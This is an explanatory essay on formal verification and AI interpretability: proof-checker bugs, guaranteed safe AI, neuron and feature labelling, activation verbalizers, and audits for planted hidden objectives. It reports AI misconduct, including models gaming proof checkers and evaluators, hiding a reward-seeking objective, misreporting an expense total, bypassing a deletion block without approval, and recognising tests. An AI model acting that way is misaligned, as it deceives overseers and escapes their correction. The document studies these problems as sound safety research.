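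Proof checkers can be wrong too. In the proof checker Lean, a part called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a bug that would let Lean 3's kernel accept a false theorem. The current version, Lean 4, needed fixes for two such bugs in one week of July 2026. The researcher Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean (2026)). Ramana Kumar used the other, with AI assistance, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report (skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

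Running a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution. The checker nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar exploited, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs (Lean, 2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof relied on a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean handles pieces of text.

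None of these bugs invalidates an honest proof, since a false proof has to exploit a bug to be accepted. The risk is small for human mathematicians but larger for an AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof. Training could favour any accepted proof, including a false one, as it favoured the coding agent that removed its evaluators' log markers. AI also helps people find such bugs first, and the fixes so far have been quick.

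A proof about a program's source code also relies on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes how an AI agent tried to write working programs that give wrong results because of known errors in a popular compiler. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid this problem by proving theorems about the machine instructions themselves, as OSS-Verify does. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (October 2026), Leip reports a similar proof for a complete program on the kind of processor found in most desktop computers.

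This removes the need to trust the compiler, but the mathematical description of the processor must still be trusted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the description they used, even though it comes from the organisation that maintains the processor standard. Evolved hardware would be much harder to verify. A proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's tone detector could have been valid and still wrong about the chip, because the circuit used physical effects that the diagram leaves out.

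### The guaranteed safe AI programme

The most ambitious plan for formal verification in AI safety is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published in 2024. They want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. Each guarantee would have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
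- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

For an AI that manages an electricity grid, the world model might describe how switching a power line on or off changes the load on the others, and how demand varies with the weather. The specification might require that the chance of an overload in the next hour stays below one in a million. The verifier would then have to prove that the AI's plan meets this requirement, and nobody would need to know how the AI came up with the plan.

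PocketFlow's policy needs no world model because it refers only to files, tools and steps, all of which the software can detect. Most of what people care about happens outside the software. For example, whether a $90 payment does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs establish facts about symbols, not about the physical world, and that nobody has the models or measurements to rule out the threats that matter most, such as an engineered virus. Supporters can reply that engineers also certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect models, and that a probabilistic guarantee is more useful than none. This reply is strongest where engineers already have good models, as they do for power grids. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to people, since no one can predict mathematically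 how a person will respond to an argument.

The British government's research agency ARIA has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Since then, progress has been fastest in writing proofs. Moon and Varshney credit Dalrymple and colleagues with identifying the manual labour of building specifications, models and proofs as a bottleneck. The AI pipeline they built to address it completed every proof it attempted in four runs on two small agents. World models are much further behind. The xv6 theorem needed a model of only one type of processor, its memory and a few devices, and experts who had used that model for years had not noticed the bug in it.

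## Automated interpretability and its limits

Formal verification can't cover most of what a trained neural network does, so interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside the network. Since 2023 they have increasingly used AI systems for this work, because people can do very little of it by hand.

A trained model's files contain only numbers, called weights. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion of them. Reading one per second without a break would take nearly 48 years, and today's leading models are far larger. More people could share the reading, but they could read every weight and still have no idea what the model would do. Each weight only sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, and its contribution depends on the other weights. Anthropic says of large language models that "nobody really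 knows how they work internally".

Computers can't simply search for the answer either, because some questions about a network take too long to be practical in the worst case. Researchers make more progress by observing the network as it processes text. Each neuron takes a value, its "activation", at every token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers can compare these activations with the text to look for patterns.

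### Describing one neuron at a time

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 look for these patterns in every neuron of GPT-2:

1. Show GPT-4 some passages with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token of a passage.
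3. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cities and more weakly to months. GPT-4 might describe it as responding to "names of cities" or "names of months":

| | Paris | in | April | was | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
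| Real activation | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "names of months" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A simple version of the score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p, whose averages are ā and p̄:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The real activations average 3 and each set of predictions averages 2. The score is 70/80, or 0.875, for "names of cities" and 20/80, or 0.25, for "names of months". "Names of cities" scores well even though it misses half of what the neuron responds to, and it could have scored a perfect 1 on a passage that mentioned no months.

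OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and the method worked less well on larger models. Descriptions by more capable models scored higher on average, so the method might improve as AI does, but the networks it has to explain are also growing.

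A high score also doesn't show that a description is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions in two stricter ways. The first test checked whether a neuron responds to all texts about the concept and to no others. The second changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model then behaved as if the concept had changed. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect described.

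### Learned features

Many real neurons, like the one in the example, respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. A pattern across many neurons can be easier to describe. Suppose two neurons have activations of (4, 4) at "Paris" and (4, 0) at "April". The first neuron's activation is the same for both words, but the pair of activations is different. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such patterns, or "features", and rebuilds each internal state from only a few of them.

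AI can then label the features in the same way it labelled neurons. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with a cheap model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A person who spent five minutes on each feature would need more than 60 years of full-time work to label them all. EleutherAI also found that the AI's labels resembled people's.

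Anthropic used learned features to examine Claude Mythos Preview before its release. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of those tests, reports that the features' labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels help investigators find the moments worth studying, but it is easy to read too much into them. For example, the guilt and shame feature might be active because the model is processing a novel about guilt.

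In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which compared ways to detect requests with harmful intent. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did better than detectors built from features learned by sparse autoencoders, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

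A probe is a good choice if somebody already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it, but an inspector of an evolved system may have neither. Learned features can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but only if the dictionary of features contains it, and these dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict.

### Turning internal states into text

A newer tool produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, turns an internal state into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an internal state:

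1. Take an internal state h, a long list of activations, from the original model.
2. Have the verbalizer describe h in a few short paragraphs.
3. Have the reconstructor produce a new state ĥ from the description alone.
4. Reward the verbalizer if ĥ is close to h, adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer, and repeat with other states.

This resembles the method used on GPT-2, where a description was also good if a second model could predict activity from it. The difference is that the score now trains the describer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as a fraction, in which h̄ is the average state and E is the average over many examples:

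fraction explained = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average state every time gives an error of 20 and using the descriptions gives an error of 6, the descriptions account for 1 − 6/20, or 0.7, of the variation. The three tools built for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

A description can score well without being readable or true. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would attend to in each text. That worked, but it gave the tool unknown biases from another model's guesses. The writing still got worse during training, much as the mathematics solutions did when OpenAI rewarded them only for correct answers. The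 researchers also checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well with the altered versions, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions often contain false details. One, produced for a poem about a carrot, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record of the model's reasoning.

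Some descriptions have led to findings that people could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

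Researchers could also test a description of the model's internal state by changing it. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into internal states, and added the difference between them to the model's state. The model then often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

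In another case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone, though a less careful reader could have taken the word "deception" at face value. A second method, which traces how features affect an output, supported part of their conclusion by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator.

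### Lists of words

Another tool that Anthropic introduced in 2026 gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and call it the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change in an internal state would change the model's final layer at that token and later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a new state h, they compute

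lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the model's table for turning its final state into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens at the top of the list are those the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write. Averaging over many texts separates a concept the model is ready to mention from a word it is just about to write.

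In one model that researchers had trained to score well on a flawed scoring system, the list included "reward" and "bias". In another that tended to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". The lens doesn't use a second language model to write a description, so it can't invent details like the white jacket. But single words leave more for the reader to interpret. "Trick" could refer to the model's own plan or to something in the code it is reading.

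The lens also covers only part of what happens in a model. It detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the patterns it can identify. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version from October, which discards groups of states that produce noisy readings. In early tests, it showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

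### Tests with a planted answer

To find out whether these tools help investigators, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and then ask people or AI agents to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases while hiding its reason for doing so.

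Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents that conduct their own investigations. The agents question the model, examine its internal states, and form and test hypotheses. The results so far are:

| Investigators | What they could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, 2025 | Model internals and training data | 3 out of 3 |
| One human team, 2025 | Conversations with the model | 0 out of 1 |
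| AI agent, 2025 | Several tools, including learned features | 13% of attempts |
| Same agent, combining many investigations | As above | 42% |
| AI agent, 2026, without text descriptions | No training data | Under 3% |
| AI agent, 2026, with text descriptions | No training data | 12–15% |

The last two rows, from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), are the clearest evidence that access to internals helps. The human results are less clear because the successful teams also had the training data, and the other condition had only one team. The 2025 and 2026 percentages aren't comparable because the agents used different models and software.

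Even with the new tool, the AI investigator failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct report (1 − 0.88²⁰). But on average only two or three would be correct, and somebody would have to identify them. In the experiment, a grading program picked out the correct reports using a rubric that contained the answer, which a developer auditing a new model would not have.

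A clean report from a single attempt therefore means little. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the investigator finds such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.086

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones, which might have no name and no single document behind them. This model had learned about its own biases from documents that gave them a name and a source, and the text descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study. Agents that could search the documents found the study almost at once, without looking inside the model.

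Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also relied on earlier research to choose which layer to read. That research had located the relevant feature just before the middle of the model, so they read a layer there. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth they had used in other tests, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An inspector of an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or examine several.

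The tool helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a single cause, but didn't help them find significantly more behaviours. The learned features didn't reliably help, with or without training data. In January 2026 Anthropic also reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. A flaw that rarely affects behaviour would presumably be harder to catch.

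### What developers use before release

Anthropic now uses text descriptions in its pre-release tests, partly because models have become good at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the model could tell real conversations from imitations with 95% accuracy when asked to compare them, up from 72% for Opus 4.7.

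The descriptions suggest that models recognise tests more often than they say. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in 16% of transcripts, though the model never wrote that it suspected one. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems, but under 1% for real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe what the model really represented, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the tests more realistic, and it rose when they strengthened the internal pattern associated with being tested.

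The percentages are rough because the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if any one of them indicated awareness. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own writing did.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic automated most of the work:

1. AI monitors flag transcripts in which the model's behaviour looks concerning.
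2. The verbalizer describes the model's internal states in those transcripts.
3. An investigator based on Claude looks for descriptions that conflict with the model's stated reasoning or go beyond it.
4. Claude groups the findings into themes.
5. People review the result.

In one case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the doubled total without noting the overlap. In another case, the model got around a block on deleting records. The descriptions just before this suggested that it was treating the deletion as approved, although the user had not approved it.

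The expense total and the missing approval are real faults that a reviewer can check without trusting the descriptions. Only the explanations depend on the tool. But the investigator reads transcripts that already look concerning, so it will miss problems that have no outward sign, and only access to the model's internals could reveal those. Anthropic also took most of the internal states from an early version of the model rather than the released one.

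A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes a similar process for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence connected the model's awareness of the test to something it did. 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that the published results don't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't tell how much to discount its test results.

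Developers don't always have these tools when they need them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that neither METR's 91-page report on the July break-in at Hugging Face nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions interpretability. METR's team could not run the model mainly responsible. The tools might not have helped much. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long agent tasks in complex environments.

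### Reading what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this takes much less work to read than their internal states. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. But written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what a model does. The AI Security Institute gave Claude models the start of a task in which the model was already undermining safety research, and examined how they continued. Their reasoning conflicted with their output in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, 15.6% for Mythos 5, and between 2.7% and 5.4% for three earlier models. Models may also write down less of their reasoning in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude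 models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much partial understanding can do

Two leading interpretability teams no longer make complete understanding their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether their methods help. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team long hoped to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact, but it now focuses on work that should improve safety within about 18 months.

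Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, defends the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a test. Researchers found the pattern of activations associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's internal states. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's proposal. The researchers could learn that the model's perfect score was unreliable without knowing how it recognises tests. The 8% may not be the true rate either, because altering a model's internal states can make it behave strangely.

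The review broadly supports the new approach but raises the question of how researchers would notice if a practice task stopped reflecting real safety. This is a serious problem for the tests with planted objectives, because researchers who keep whichever tools do best on these tests may end up with tools that are good at finding planted objectives and little else. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in evolved programs.

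Partial understanding is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. One strange description can lead investigators to a faulty set of training data, which they can then examine directly. To conclude that a model has no hidden objective, they would need to know that their tools cover every place one could be, and current tools leave out a good deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in a model can't be put into words.

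Each text description also covers only a single internal state, at one layer and one token, while the model processes a particular text. It doesn't explain how the model computed that state or what the model would do with a different text. This limits its use for containment, because an inspector deciding whether to release a model needs to predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. These tools therefore work more like a monitor on a running system than an inspection of the model itself.

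### Judging the explanation

People who read an AI-written explanation don't have to understand the weights themselves, but they do have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The verbalizer that writes it is as large as the model it describes, and nobody can read the verbalizer's weights either. If a third model checked the verbalizer, people would have to decide whether to believe the third model. For Opus 5, the monitors, the verbalizer, the investigator and the program that grouped the findings were all AI systems, and the last three were based on Claude. If they share a blind spot, adding more of them won't reveal it.

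Formal verification ends this chain with a proof checker, which people can study and test. The closest equivalent in automated interpretability is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single descriptions were too noisy to show which claims to trust.

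They argue that the verbalizer may report honestly even if the original model would not. The verbalizer receives only one internal state, without the surrounding text, and its training rewards it for describing that state as fully as possible. This is a reasonable argument for using the verbalizer rather than asking the model about itself. But the verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, and it can add inferences that the state doesn't contain.

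People can still test particular claims without trusting the explainer, by looking for the training data it points to or by changing an internal state and observing the effect. They need to understand a claim well enough to know what would disprove it, without being misled by a suggestive word such as "deception". This requires much less than understanding the whole model, but each claim takes skill and time to test. People can't test an explanation this way if it uses concepts they don't have. Bills and colleagues expected this to happen with some neurons, which might represent things that humans have no words for.

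Volume is a limit here too, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines. A 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of description, far more than anyone would read, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical even for a computer to process in full. They therefore examine only selected parts of long transcripts and can't use the tool on everything a model does during training.

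Inspecting a system that keeps changing would take more computing. Training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, not counting the preparatory training. The tools seem to keep working when developers train a model a little further, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not studied this carefully. If a system changed its own weights every hour, its operators would need to know how far it could change before the tool's descriptions became unreliable.
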